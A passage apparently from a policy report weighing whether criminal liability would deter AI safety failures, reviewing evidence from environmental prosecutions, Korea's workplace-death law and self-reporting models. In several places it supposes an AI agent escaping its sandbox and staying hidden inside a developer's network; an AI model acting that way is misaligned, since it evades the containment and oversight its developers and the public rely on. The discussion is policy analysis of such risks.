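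The prison result is fragile, however. In two versions that allowed for causation in both directions, a higher prison rate went with more dumping in the same year, by 0.8 to 0.9 percent per point. Courts may punish more harshly when dumping is getting worse, but those versions were supposed to remove that effect. In another version, the current year's rate had an effect of +0.72 and the previous year's −0.92, so the two nearly cancelled out. The previous year's rate was also statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in only two of six versions. (A result at that level would arise by chance less than one time in 20 if there were no real effect.)

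The trial result has a different weakness, because part of it could come from how the trial rate is calculated. Suppose a county normally identifies 20 suspects a year and tries 10. One year the police identify 30 suspects, but the courts, still working through older cases, again try 10. The trial rate falls from 50 to 33 percent as recorded crime jumps, even though neither change caused the other. Delays like this clearly affected the data, since in about a tenth of observations more people stood trial than the police had identified that year. Almer and Goeschl also found a trial effect only within the same year, as we would expect if delays produced it. But the effect also appeared in the versions of the analysis that treated enforcement as a response to crime, so delays may not explain all of it.

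Almer and Goeschl had previously studied all environmental crimes in 15 of Germany's 16 states over the same years. In *Environmental Crime and Punishment* (2010), they concluded that standing trial was one of the strongest deterrents, but that the probability of conviction and the size of fines were not. The state figures below come from the version in Almer's doctoral thesis.

| Rate that rises by one percentage point | Change in recorded crime, 15 states | Change in recorded waste crime, 44 counties |
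|---|---|---|
| Suspects who stand trial | −0.9% to −1.05% | −0.14% to −0.46% |
| Defendants convicted | Not significant | Not significant |
| Convicted offenders given a heavy fine | Not significant | Not significant at the 5% level, though about −1% in two versions |
| Convicted offenders sent to prison, same year | About −1.3% to −1.5% in most versions | From no clear effect to +0.9% |
| Convicted offenders sent to prison, previous year | Not significant | −0.7% to −1% |

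The studies agree about trials but disagree about when prison deters. In the state data, the effect of prison appears in the same year and fades when Almer uses the previous year's prison rate. In the county data, the effect appears with the previous year's rate and fades with the same year's. His statistical tests also indicated that crime might be influencing the state prison rate. An earlier analysis of the counties, in the same thesis, found no evidence that prison deterred dumping.

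Almer also reports that a higher clearance rate, the share of cases in which the police name a suspect, deters crime in the states, but this seems to be a mistake. His coefficients imply that recorded crime falls as the clearance rate rises to about 52 percent and then increases. The average rate was 59 percent, so around the average, a higher clearance rate was associated with more recorded crime.

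Almer and Goeschl attribute the stronger deterrent effect of trials, compared with convictions, to publicity. German law protects the privacy of suspects, so a trial may be the first time that neighbours and customers hear about a case. Much of the damage to a defendant's reputation is therefore done before the verdict, whatever it is. Almer concludes, in support of regulation, that officials could gain some of this effect without the cost of criminal trials by making their own proceedings more public. An AI regulator could follow his suggestion by holding open hearings on serious safety failures.

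Neither German study can separate the effect of prosecution from that of administrative enforcement. Germany has many administrative offences alongside its environmental crimes, according to the research project EFFACE, but Almer and Goeschl had no data on administrative fines. If counties that prosecute more also fine more, some of the apparent effect of trials is due to the fines. Almer writes that his results are "not conclusive evidence" that criminal sanctions are superior to regulatory ones.

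### What fines achieve without a trial

Fines for water pollution in the United States seem to have been a strong deterrent. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, followed 217 large pulp and paper mills in 23 regulatory jurisdictions from 1988 to 1996. The mills measured their own discharges of two common pollutants and reported them every month. They committed 423 violations, but regulators imposed only 24 fines for them, averaging $48,000.

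Shimshack and Ward estimate that the probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state in the year after a fine. Almost all of this came from the regulator's tougher reputation among mills generally, which alone reduced the probability by an estimated 64 percent. Including the extra effect on the fined mill brings the reduction to 67 percent. The reputation effect shrank to about 27 percent in the second year. A much simpler comparison of violation rates in years after a fine with those in other years gave a similar result of 62 percent.

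Formal orders and notices without a financial penalty had no detectable effect. This finding fits poorly with Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, which relies on warnings to resolve most cases. Warnings may still work where a fine is likely to follow, but these mills had little reason to expect one.

The mills rarely broke the rules, so the two-thirds reduction is smaller than it sounds beside the German results. The 423 violations amount to about two a year per jurisdiction, so a typical fine would have prevented one or two. On this crude measure, one fine prevented more violations than one German trial but fewer than one German prison sentence. The comparison can't establish which sanction is better, because a month of excess discharge from a paper mill isn't equivalent to a pile of dumped waste. It does suggest that a modest fine can change behaviour if other companies notice it.

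Larger fines helped only a little. Shimshack and Ward found that a 1 percent larger fine went with 0.11 percent fewer violations the following year. The economist Hilary Sigman found a similarly modest response in a 1998 study of illegal used-oil dumping in the United States. Almer and Goeschl report her elasticity as −0.18, meaning that 10 percent more administrative enforcement went with about 1.8 percent fewer reported offences. That is within the converted range for German trials, so the comparison gives no sign that prosecution deters more than administrative enforcement.

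Still, the paper mills risked fines for exceeding their limits, and employees who deliberately falsified the monthly reports risked prison. Shimshack and Ward regard the threat of prison as a reason to trust the reports. They also checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference. A difference would have suggested that mills lied at other times. The system therefore resembled the middle position, with fines for violations and prosecution for lies. Its success is evidence that the combination can work, but nobody knows how well the fines would have worked without the criminal penalty for lying.

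Reviews of the literature have not settled whether prosecution deters pollution. Cohen (2000), in *Empirical Research on the Deterrent Effect of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, found surprisingly few studies, most of them about oil spills or particular industries such as paper, where good data existed. Gray and Shimshack (2011) concluded that inspections and penalties reduce violations, both at the plants that regulators target and at others. But they listed the effect of tools other than administrative and civil action among five unresolved questions, and criminal prosecution is the most obvious of those tools.

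In 2014, Sally Simpson and colleagues reviewed research on corporate crime in general for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. They found no reliable deterrent effect from punitive sanctions used alone. Combinations of measures, such as inspections, penalties and education, gave better results. The paper mill results are consistent with this, since frequent inspections accompanied the fines. The review's findings count against creating a new AI crime without changing the rest of the enforcement system, but a study of a combined programme can't separate the effects of its parts.

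To learn what prosecution adds to deterrence, researchers would need similar violations that went to prosecutors in some places and to regulators in others, for reasons unrelated to how serious they were. A change in the law that moved one type of offence from the courts to a regulator could provide such a comparison. Comparing existing cases would mislead, because prosecutors choose the worst ones.

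### The stigma of a criminal case

Supporters of prosecution can reply that counting violations is the wrong test, because a criminal case also damages the offender's reputation. If customers and investors avoid the company as a result, its share price should fall by more than the expected fines and clean-up costs, and the difference is a measure of the lost reputation.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) looked for this excess in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* and found almost none. They studied 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share values fell by an average of 1.69 percent on the first news of an allegation and 1.58 percent on the announcement of formal charges. In the cases with penalty data, fines and damages averaged $13.2 million, and cleanup or compliance costs averaged $93.6 million. When they excluded cases that first became public at settlement, lost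 reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall in value, too little to distinguish from zero. The asset manager Mirova gives their main figures in a summary under the same title.

The losses depended on the size of the eventual fine or damages, not on who brought the case. A replication, *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019), confirmed the result and then repeated the analysis with newer cases. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and the average reputational loss was still insignificant.

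Fraud affects a company's reputation very differently from pollution. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated that companies caught falsifying their accounts lost over 7.5 times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. The likely reason is that fraud hurts people who do business with the company and can take their money elsewhere, while pollution mostly hurts people who have no dealings with it.

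If AI markets work in the same way, customers and investors will punish a developer more for lying to them about safety than for letting an agent damage somebody else's systems. Nearly all the deterrence against harming outsiders would then have to come from fines, because the market would add little. A developer proven to have lied would lose more, but mainly because of what customers learned about it, and they might learn just as much from a regulator's public finding as from a conviction.

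Share prices also measure only investors' losses. German criminal courts try individuals, not companies, so Almer and Goeschl's trial results concern the shame and disruption that individual defendants face. The two findings are compatible, because a public trial may frighten a manager even if a criminal charge against the company barely affects its shareholders. If so, the stigma argument is stronger for charging individuals than for a purely corporate offence like Slabe's.

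### Recent studies

Research from the 2020s has mostly reinforced the case for catching and punishing offenders reliably. In *Sticks, Carrots, and Environmental Crime*, Germani, Castaldo and Ker studied criminal proceedings for five types of environmental offence in Italy's 20 regions between 2006 and 2016. Regions with higher conviction rates had slightly fewer proceedings the next year. Slow courts seemed to matter more. Where the average criminal trial was 100 days longer, there were about 1.9 more proceedings per 100,000 people for each type of offence, compared with an average of about 11.6. This link was no longer statistically significant in one of the tests that allowed for similarities within each type of offence.

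The Italian evidence deserves less weight than the German. Germani and colleagues counted proceedings instead of offences, so a region whose prosecutors open few cases appears to have few offences. They controlled for differences between northern, central and southern Italy but not between individual regions, and regions with slow courts may differ in many other ways. They also argue that tougher sentences risk achieving little unless the authorities become more likely to detect and convict offenders. This argument is relevant to Italy's new AI crime, Article 437-bis, because its prison terms do not make the police better at finding faults inside a developer's systems.

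American prosecutions are also rare. In *Does the Criminal Enforcement of Federal Environmental Law Deter Environmental Crime?*, Ozymy and Ozymy (2023) examined 2,588 prosecutions that followed EPA criminal investigations between 1983 and 2019, about 70 a year. They concluded that companies covered by the Clean Air Act had a very low chance of detection and prosecution. They did not measure whether companies behaved better when prosecutions increased, and they acknowledge that it is hard to know whether the threat of prosecution is strong enough to deter.

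Researchers also have not settled whether the odds of punishment matter more than its size. In the formula *ES = p × S*, the two are interchangeable, but managers may respond to them differently. *Certainty of Punishment* notes that earlier field studies, including those by Sigman and by Shimshack and Ward, estimated the two effects separately without formally comparing them.

### How much applies to AI developers

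The pollution findings apply best to misconduct that someone chooses because it saves money. Shimshack and Ward treat excess discharges as a choice, since purely accidental violations are unusual at a well-maintained mill. A developer that skips a required test or runs an agent despite a known fault makes a similar choice. A developer that doesn't realise its sandbox is faulty isn't weighing a penalty against a gain at that moment. The threat of a penalty may still push it to look for faults earlier, but the pollution studies provide little evidence on whether it does.

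Shimshack and Ward found that one fine changed behaviour at paper mills across a state, which gives some reason to expect a first AI case, civil or criminal, to influence the whole industry. Frontier developers may pay even closer attention to one another than paper mills do, because there are only a few of them and their lawyers would study the first large penalty under any AI law. The effect on the mills faded within two years, so regulators would have to keep bringing cases.

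Fines are less promising for AI developers because the developers are so wealthy. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) found no significant relationship between environmental penalties and company size. Brady and colleagues found that average penalties had since risen, but had fallen relative to companies' market value. In the 2005 share-price study, legal costs averaged 2.26 percent of the violator's value. For a developer worth $500 billion, that share would be $11.3 billion, more than 11,000 times SB 53's cap on the penalty for a single violation.

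A fall in recorded violations would also be harder to interpret for AI than for pollution. Almer and Goeschl warn that offenders may respond to enforcement by hiding their crimes better. A neighbour can find dumped waste, but an agent that escapes its sandbox and stays inside the developer's network may leave traces that only the developer can see. A new criminal law could therefore reduce reported escapes by leading companies to improve their sandboxes or to stop looking for escapes.

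The worst AI failures may also be too rare to show whether any law is working. Shimshack and Ward had 32,953 monthly observations. Suppose there are five frontier developers and each has a disastrous containment failure once in ten years on average. That would mean an average of five disasters per decade, or 2.5 if a new criminal law halved the risk. Even if the law had no effect, chance alone would produce two or fewer disasters in about one decade in eight, so a decade with few disasters would be weak evidence that the law had worked. Regulators would learn sooner by tracking more common events, such as skipped tests and minor escapes, provided that companies report them honestly.

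## Evidence from workplaces on whether criminal liability prevents deaths

Workplace safety allows a more direct test than the pollution studies, which count broken rules, because governments count deaths and companies find them hard to hide. Injuries are easier to hide. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* reports that many Korean workplaces avoid reporting them, often to escape punishment. South Korea is the most useful case. Since January 2022, its chief executives have risked prison if their neglect of safety leads to a worker's death. For the first two years the law covered only larger workplaces, so researchers can compare them with smaller ones. They have found no clear fall in deaths that they can credit to the law. In October 2026, South Korea added fines linked to profit.

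### A crime for chief executives

South Korea's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) places a safety duty on the person who represents a business and has general authority over it, or who has equivalent authority over its safety. That executive must:

- set up and run a safety management system with the necessary staff and money;
- take steps to stop accidents from recurring;
- carry out government orders to correct hazards;
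- manage the business so that it meets its duties under other safety laws.

Neglecting these duties is a crime only if it results in a serious accident, such as a death. For a death, the executive faces at least one year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $700,000), or both. For serious injuries or disease, the maximum is seven years in prison or a fine of 100 million won. The company can also be fined up to 5 billion won over a death, unless it took proper care to prevent the executive's violation.

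The Act therefore resembles Slabe's proposed AI offence because it applies only after harm, but it can punish individuals as well as companies, and prosecutors must prove that the executive neglected a duty. The one-year minimum sentence is less severe than it looks because Korean judges can suspend sentences of up to three years.

The Act took effect on 27 January 2022 for workplaces with at least 50 employees and for construction projects worth at least 5 billion won. It began to cover smaller ones two years later, but businesses with fewer than five employees remain exempt.

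### Deaths before and after the Act

The delay for small workplaces allows a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change at workplaces the law covers with the change at workplaces it does not. Suppose the death rate at large workplaces falls from 4 to 3 per 100,000 workers after the law starts, while the rate at small workplaces falls from 8 to 7.5. The estimated effect is (3 − 4) − (7.5 − 8), or −0.5 per 100,000. The other 0.5 of the fall at large workplaces would probably have happened without the law.

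Park, Woo and Lee made this comparison in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, using national accident statistics from 2017 to 2023. They found no statistically significant national reduction in injuries or deaths, but the rate of occupational disease in construction fell significantly (coefficient −0.067, p < 0.015).

The disease result is hard to interpret. Many occupational diseases develop over years, so better prevention would seldom show up within two years. Dividing the data by industry and by outcome also creates many comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one will show a strong result by chance. If researchers ran 20 independent tests of a law that had no effect, they would have about a 26 percent chance of getting at least one result this strong.

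The finding on deaths also has problems, some of which could hide a real effect. Owners of small workplaces knew from January 2021 that the Act would apply to them in three years. If they prepared early, deaths would have fallen in the comparison group as well. Large companies must also protect their contractors' workers, many of whom work for small firms. If the statistics list those workers under their own employer, lives saved by the Act would appear as fewer deaths in the comparison group. The data also cover only two years of enforcement, when courts had decided very few cases, and Park and colleagues call for longer monitoring.

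National totals give a longer view. Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) gives the labour ministry's count of deaths that required an accident investigation:

| January to September | Deaths | Changes in the law or its enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 510 | The Act starts to cover larger workplaces |
| 2023 | 459 | None of note |
| 2024 | 443 | The Act reaches workplaces with 5 to 49 employees |
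| 2025 | 457 | A new government takes office in June and announces profit-linked fines in September |
| 2026 | 366 | Stricter government inspections |

Deaths fell by about 3.6 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, but they had been falling long before the Act. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) reports 15.56 deaths per 100,000 insured workers in 2000 and 4.31 in 2021, an average fall of about 6 percent a year. The comparison is rough because the first figure is based on the number of deaths and the second on a rate, but it gives no sign that the Act sped up the decline. Korea's rate could also have fallen much further, since the rate in 15 EU countries was 1.46 in 2018.

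*Fewer workers die at industrial sites* (Kim, 2024) reported that the government had doubts about the Act even after deaths fell in 2023.

A building slump makes the figures even harder to interpret. Bizhankook's *A Construction Worker Didn’t Come Home Again Today* reports that construction deaths fell from 341 in 2022 to 276 in 2024, while building starts fell by about 24 percent in 2023 and another 6 percent in 2024. The number of construction workers barely changed, so deaths per worker fell by about 17 percent, but deaths per building start rose by about 13 percent. Both measures are imperfect because work continues for years after a project starts, and workers who keep their jobs in a slump may spend fewer hours on site.

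The 20 percent drop in 2026 is too large to attribute to chance alone. Deaths fell by 91, while chance would typically move totals of this size by about 30 from one year to the next. Deaths fell by similar proportions at workplaces with fewer than 50 employees (18.9 percent) and at larger ones (21.4 percent). The ministry credits stricter inspections and greater efforts by employers. But construction accounts for most of the drop, so the state of the building industry may again explain part of it.

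### Slow cases and suspended sentences

The South Korean parliament's research service, NARS, reviewed the Act in August 2025 and concluded that it had not achieved its goals. It examined all 1,252 cases, according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*, and found that 917 (73 percent) were still under investigation. Courts had acquitted 10.7 percent of defendants and suspended 85.7 percent of sentences, compared with 3.1 percent and 36.5 percent in criminal cases generally. The average fine was 72.8 million won, about $51,000, or 1.5 percent of the maximum fine for a company over a death.

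These comparisons probably exaggerate how lenient the judges were. Ordinary criminal cases include thieves and repeat offenders, whereas a typical executive on trial under the Act meant no harm and has no record. The percentages also come from a small number of verdicts. Bizhankook reports that courts had decided only 31 cases by the end of 2024, with 29 convictions that led to four prison sentences, 23 suspended sentences and two fines.

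Prison sentences have remained rare. Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026) covers the convictions that became final in the first half of 2026, which concerned 37 workplaces and 38 deaths. Of 39 executives and managers, one went to prison and 36 received suspended sentences. If prosecutors convicted an executive after half of all deaths caused by neglect, and one in 39 of those executives went to prison for four years, the expected prison time per death would be about 19 days. If the share sent to prison instead matched the share in verdicts up to the end of 2024, it would be about 100 days.

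The harshest sentence followed a June 2024 fire at the battery maker Aricell that killed 23 people. In September 2025 a court sentenced Aricell's chief executive to 15 years in prison, but an appeal court later cut this to four.

In the oldest case, the trial court acquitted the most senior defendants. Three workers died when a quarry owned by Sampyo Industrial collapsed on 29 January 2022, two days after the Act took effect. The court gave its verdict more than four years later, on 10 February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Court* reported that prosecutors had charged Jeong Dowon, the chairman of the parent group, as the person with final authority. The judge accepted that he attended briefings and sometimes gave instructions, but found too little evidence that he oversaw the whole business, including its safety work. She also acquitted the subsidiary's former chief executive, because prosecutors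 had not shown that he ordered the work to be done without safety measures or knew that it was. Four lower-ranking officials received suspended sentences for negligence, and the company was fined 100 million won under a different law.

The Federation of Korean Trade Unions warned that large corporate groups could now deliberately spread responsibility so that nobody at the top holds enough of it to be convicted. AI companies could do the same, for example by running their most dangerous tests in a subsidiary whose chief executive has little say over budgets or launch dates.

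Employers and unions agree that the Act affects small firms most. The Korea Enterprises Federation complains, according to Asia Business Daily, that courts mostly punish the heads of small workplaces with little money or staff, and it sees this as a reason to relax the law. The construction workers' union said in January 2025 that no large builder with repeated deaths had yet been punished, and it wants the law enforced against bigger companies.

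### "Bulletproof documents"

Construction firms responded to the Act by appointing chief safety officers and setting up or enlarging safety departments, according to Bizhankook. But much of the effort seems to have gone into protecting executives. Six weeks after the Act took effect, a safety manager told Asia Business Daily (*Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss*) that the only thing that had increased on site was the paperwork headquarters demanded. Prosecutors have to prove that neglect by executives caused the accident, and law firms were meanwhile preparing to argue that it had not.

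A few interviews from the first weeks of a law are weak evidence, but the convictions suggest that the habit could last. In the 29 guilty verdicts, the courts most often cited missing procedures for finding and correcting hazards (24 cases) and missing standards for evaluating safety managers (22 cases). Only six verdicts cited a failure to prepare and spend the necessary budget. A company can avoid the most common findings largely by writing procedures down and keeping records that people followed them. Choi Myeong-ki, a safety expert, told Bizhankook that companies had the required staff and organisation on paper, but that these did not work properly on building sites.

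Even an executive who takes the threat of prison seriously may not be able to prevent an accident. *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024) uses game theory to argue that making executives more liable does not guarantee fewer accidents, and that the result depends on how much control they have over their workers. If an executive cannot influence what happens on site, the threat mainly gives her a reason to protect herself legally.

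### Fines of up to 5 percent of profit

Reuters' *S. Korea to fine companies up to 5% of profit* (2025) reported the government's plan to link fines to operating profit. The lawmakers behind the bill argued that criminal cases took too long and often ended in fines or suspended sentences, according to The Korea Times' *Ruling party pushes 5% profit fine for workplace deaths amid business worries*. The National Assembly passed the bill by 161 votes to 52 on 1 October 2026. The government promulgated it on 27 October, and it takes effect in late April 2027.

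According to Lee (2026), *1년간 3인 이상 사망 사업장에 영업이익 5% 과징금…내년 4월 시행*, the labour ministry will be able to fine an employer if three or more workers die within a year because the employer broke its safety duties. The maximum fine will be 5 percent of the employer's average operating profit over three years or 3 billion won (about $2.1 million), whichever is greater. A committee will set the amount based on the violations, the number of deaths, the company's size and its prevention efforts. Executives can still be prosecuted because the Serious Accidents Punishment Act stays in force.

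Large companies could face much higher fines under the new rule. Three researchers suffocated at Hyundai Motor's Ulsan plant in November 2024, and the company was fined 545 million won. The Korea Times puts the new maximum at about 330 billion won, roughly 600 times as much. A 1 percent chance of that maximum would have an expected cost of 3.3 billion won, about six times Hyundai's actual fine.

Small companies and those without profits face the flat maximum of 3 billion won. Choi (2026), in *'3명 이상 산재사망 영업익 5% 과징금' 국회 통과, 아리셀·안전공업에 적용하면?*, calculates that this maximum would have applied to Aricell, which lost 4.2 billion won in 2024 on sales of 2.6 billion. That is more than Aricell's sales for the year, but it would be trivial for a loss-making AI developer with billions from investors. The labour ministry had considered a second limit of 3 percent of turnover, but the final law did not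 include it.

The threshold of three deaths also limits how often the ministry can use the fine. At the average death rate in 2021, a company would need about 70,000 workers to expect three deaths a year, and only deaths that result from a violation count. Smaller employers will rarely reach the threshold except through a disaster like Aricell's. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions welcomed the law but doubted it would prevent many deaths, because so few employers would qualify for the fine. Business groups object that no shipbuilding or construction company can reduce the risk to zero, so a company becomes more likely to be fined as it grows.

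Other parts of the reform apply before anyone dies. The labour minister will be able to stop work when a serious accident is imminent, and people who report violations can receive rewards. Kim & Chang's *Enhancement of EHS Regulations* (2026) describes earlier amendments that require larger employers to publish their safety plans, spending and accident records, and introduce fines of up to 10 million won for failing to assess risks. The law firm adds that the fine could count against an executive in a later criminal case. These fines are small, but officials can impose them before neglect has hurt anyone, which the 2021 Act does not allow.

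### Publicity and random inspections

American researchers have better evidence on measures cheaper than prosecution, because they could compare similar workplaces that differed mainly by luck. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. From 2009, OSHA's regional offices generally issued one when an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 or $45,000 in most regions. A factory with penalties just above the cutoff is probably much like one just below it, so later differences between the workplaces near each factory should mostly reflect the publicity.

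Johnson found that a press release led to 73 percent fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Injuries fell as well. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. His evidence suggests that employers were mainly worried about how their own workers would react.

That could matter in AI, where skilled researchers can easily move to a competitor. A regulator's detailed account of a containment failure might prompt some of a developer's best staff to leave. But publicity may add less where the press already reports every major incident. The press releases Johnson studied also announced penalties that inspectors had already proposed, so such releases can't replace inspections or fines.

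Inspections also prevent injuries by themselves. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Johnson, compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety regulator had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26 percent more. The researchers found no detectable loss of jobs or sales, and no increase in business failures. Their later study of a federal programme that also chose some workplaces at random found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction.

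This is the strongest evidence on any of the measures here, because workplaces were selected for inspection at random. It covers injuries rather than deaths, which are too rare to study in a few hundred workplaces. Inspections combine advice with the threat of a fine, and the studies can't separate their effects. Neither study compares inspections with prosecutions. Still, the evidence that more inspections would reduce accidents is much stronger than the evidence that a new crime would.

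### Manslaughter laws in Britain and Australia

Korean legislators took Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 as a model, according to the Democratic Labour Institute (2025), the research arm of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions. Under the British law, a company is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care, and if senior managers played a substantial part in the breach. The Act punishes only the organisation, but prosecutors can still charge individuals with ordinary manslaughter.

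When the law was passed, the government expected 10 to 13 prosecutions a year, but there were only about 25 convictions in the first decade, mostly of small and medium-sized companies. The first company convicted was Cotswold Geotechnical, which had eight employees. A court fined it £385,000 in 2011 after a trench collapsed on a young geologist. Directors of small firms often supervise the work themselves, so prosecutors can link them to the failure more easily.

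There is no good estimate of the law's effect on deaths. British workplaces had been getting safer since at least the early 1980s, and the law took effect in April 2008, just as a recession was reducing construction and factory work.

Australia's laws threaten individuals more directly. The Australian Capital Territory introduced industrial manslaughter in 2004, Queensland followed in 2017, and the other states and territories have since passed similar laws. Queensland's first conviction came in 2020, when Brisbane Auto Recycling was fined A$3 million after a reversing forklift killed a worker. Its two directors received suspended sentences for a lesser offence. In Victoria, where Slabe led the effort to introduce the law, a small stonemasonry company was the first to be convicted, in 2024.

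Each state has too few workplace deaths for the laws' different starting dates to provide a good natural experiment. Suppose a state has 40 workplace deaths a year and a new law prevents 15 percent of them. Over five years, deaths would fall from about 200 to 170. Chance alone would often produce a difference of about 20, and a fall of 30 would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. Researchers could pool the states, but they would then have to separate the laws' effects from those of everything else that changed in those years.

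### Is the Korean law ineffective or just underenforced?

Supporters of criminal liability can fairly say that Korea has barely tried it. Most cases were unresolved after three years, nearly all convicted executives avoided prison, and the Sampyo chairman was acquitted at his first trial. A remote threat's failure to deter is weak evidence of what a credible threat would do. Deaths also fell sharply in the year after the 15-year Aricell sentence, but stricter inspections came at the same time, and nobody has separated their effect from that of the sentence.

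Critics can reasonably reply that Korean executives acted as if the threat were real, hiring safety officers and lawyers before any court had convicted anyone. Jung Jin-woo, a professor of safety engineering, told Bizhankook that companies and the government had greatly increased their safety staff and budgets without a meaningful drop in construction deaths. Asia Business Daily also describes a study suggesting that the Act may discourage long-term investment. If fear had already changed how companies spent money, a lack of fear can't fully explain the disappointing results.

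The evidence does not settle the dispute, because both explanations predict roughly what happened up to 2025. More convictions will help only if they change what executives who fear prosecution do. As the backlog clears, researchers could use Johnson's method to check whether workplaces near a company whose executive went to prison become safer than similar workplaces near one whose executive received a suspended sentence. For now, the Korean record is a good reason to doubt that a new crime will quickly save lives by itself, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if prosecutors enforced such a law promptly.

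It also suggests how an AI law might go wrong. If legislators threaten executives with prison for lacking a "safety management system", frontier developers will certainly produce one and document it at length. An inspector will learn more about the danger by trying to get an agent out of its sandbox than by reading those documents.

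## Whether the threat of prosecution stops companies reporting their failures

Regulators usually learn about an escaped agent only if the developer tells them. A criminal law that discouraged developers from reporting could therefore make AI less safe, even if it made some of them more careful. The evidence suggests that companies report more when they expect to be caught, and that people report less when a report can be used to punish them. The threat of prosecution can therefore increase or reduce reporting, depending on whether it falls on those who hide a failure or those who report it.

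### The price of owning up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how a regulator can encourage self-reporting without weakening deterrence. Suppose a violator has a 10 percent chance of being caught and would then face a sanction of 100. Staying silent costs 10 on average. If violators who report pay no more than 10, reporting is at least as cheap as silence, and a company that cares only about money will report. In symbols, it reports when

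r ≤ p × s

where r is the sanction for a violator who reports and p × s is the expected sanction for one who doesn't.

The discount for confessing has to be the right size. If a company that stays silent faces an expected penalty of 10, setting the penalty for confessing, r, at exactly 10 leaves deterrence unchanged. If r is 5, a company that would gain 7 from a violation has a reason to commit it and confess. If r is 15, no company confesses, because staying silent carries a lower expected penalty.

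Self-reporting saves the regulator money and uncovers far more violations. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies break a rule, and the regulator examines one company in ten at a cost of $50,000 each. Without self-reporting, it spends $5 million and finds about 20 violations. If violators can report in exchange for a reduced penalty, equal to the full penalty multiplied by the chance of being examined, all 200 come forward. The regulator then needs to examine only a tenth of the other 800, which costs $4 million.

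Kaplow and Shavell also found that the threat of prison can encourage violators to report themselves, because it raises the expected penalty for staying silent. Suppose a silent violator risks a fine of 100 and a prison term that is as bad for him as a fine of 400. At a 10 percent chance of being caught, his expected loss is 50, so the regulator can offer anyone who reports a fine of 50 and no prison. This supports the middle position's plan to prosecute concealment and leave honestly reported accidents to the regulator.

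### Why a prosecution is hard to discount

In the model, officials can set the penalty for a company that reports itself at any level, and they keep their word. Fines fit these assumptions better than convictions do, because a regulator can cut a $10 million fine to $1 million for a company that reports, but a court can't partly convict it. If a conviction bars a developer from government contracts, the developer loses them even if it confessed.

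Officials can offer companies that report violations a fine instead of a conviction, as Kaplow and Shavell propose, but a regulator usually can't bind prosecutors to that offer. Suppose a company would pay 10 on average if it stayed silent, and the regulator keeps its promise to fine it only 10 if it reports. If there is also a 5 percent chance that prosecutors will use the report to bring a case that costs the company 200, reporting costs 20 on average, twice as much as staying silent.

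Cooney, Starr and colleagues (1995) wrote in *Criminal Enforcement of Environmental Laws* that a defence lawyer in a pollution case is "constantly torn" between cooperating with the regulator and giving prosecutors only information that might prevent an indictment. Two of the four authors had led the US Justice Department's environmental crimes section before moving to private practice, so they had worked on both sides. The paper does not measure how much information companies withhold.

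The employee who has to report a failure may also be the person at risk of prosecution. An engineer might realise, for example, that she left a test environment connected to the internet. If she tells her manager, the company can report the fault, pay a small fine and earn leniency by identifying her, but her own chance of prosecution might rise from 2 percent to 20 percent. She therefore has a reason to stay silent, and the company can't report a fault it doesn't know about. Angelucci and Han model this conflict in corporate crime and ask whether the authorities should reduce the employer's sanction, the employee's or both. Where only one or two engineers understand what went wrong, leniency for the company alone is unlikely to be enough to get the failure reported.

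### Companies that would rather not look

A company must also discover a failure before it can report one. The law professor Jennifer Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that criminal liability can discourage companies from looking. In American courts, careful supervision is generally no defence for a company whose employees commit crimes. Supervision deters employees from breaking the law, but it also uncovers violations that the company can be punished for. If the second effect is larger, the company saves money by supervising less.

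A hypothetical developer has a 40 percent chance each year of seriously breaching its containment rules, and outsiders discover 10 percent of breaches. A monitoring system would cost $1 million a year and halve the chance of a breach. But it would create records, which would raise the share of breaches discovered to 60 percent.

| Fine for a breach | Expected cost without monitoring | Expected cost with monitoring |
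|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.4 × 0.1 × $50 million = $2 million | $1 million + 0.2 × 0.6 × $50 million = $7 million |
| $100 million | $4 million | $13 million |
| $50 million, cut to $5 million for a company that monitors | $2 million | $1.6 million |

Doubling the fine makes the problem worse, because the developer saves $9 million instead of $5 million by not looking. Reducing the fine for a company that monitors itself solves the problem in this example, and Arlen proposed linking penalties to monitoring in this way. Slabe's proposed AI offence would have a similar effect, because a developer could use its monitoring as evidence that it took reasonable precautions.

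Fines can also discourage companies from looking for their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes an expensive internal audit at the brewer Coors, which found that beer spilled during production was illegally emitting ethanol. Coors told the state of Colorado, which then sought more than $1 million in fines for pollution the state would never have found on its own.

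### What companies confess to the EPA

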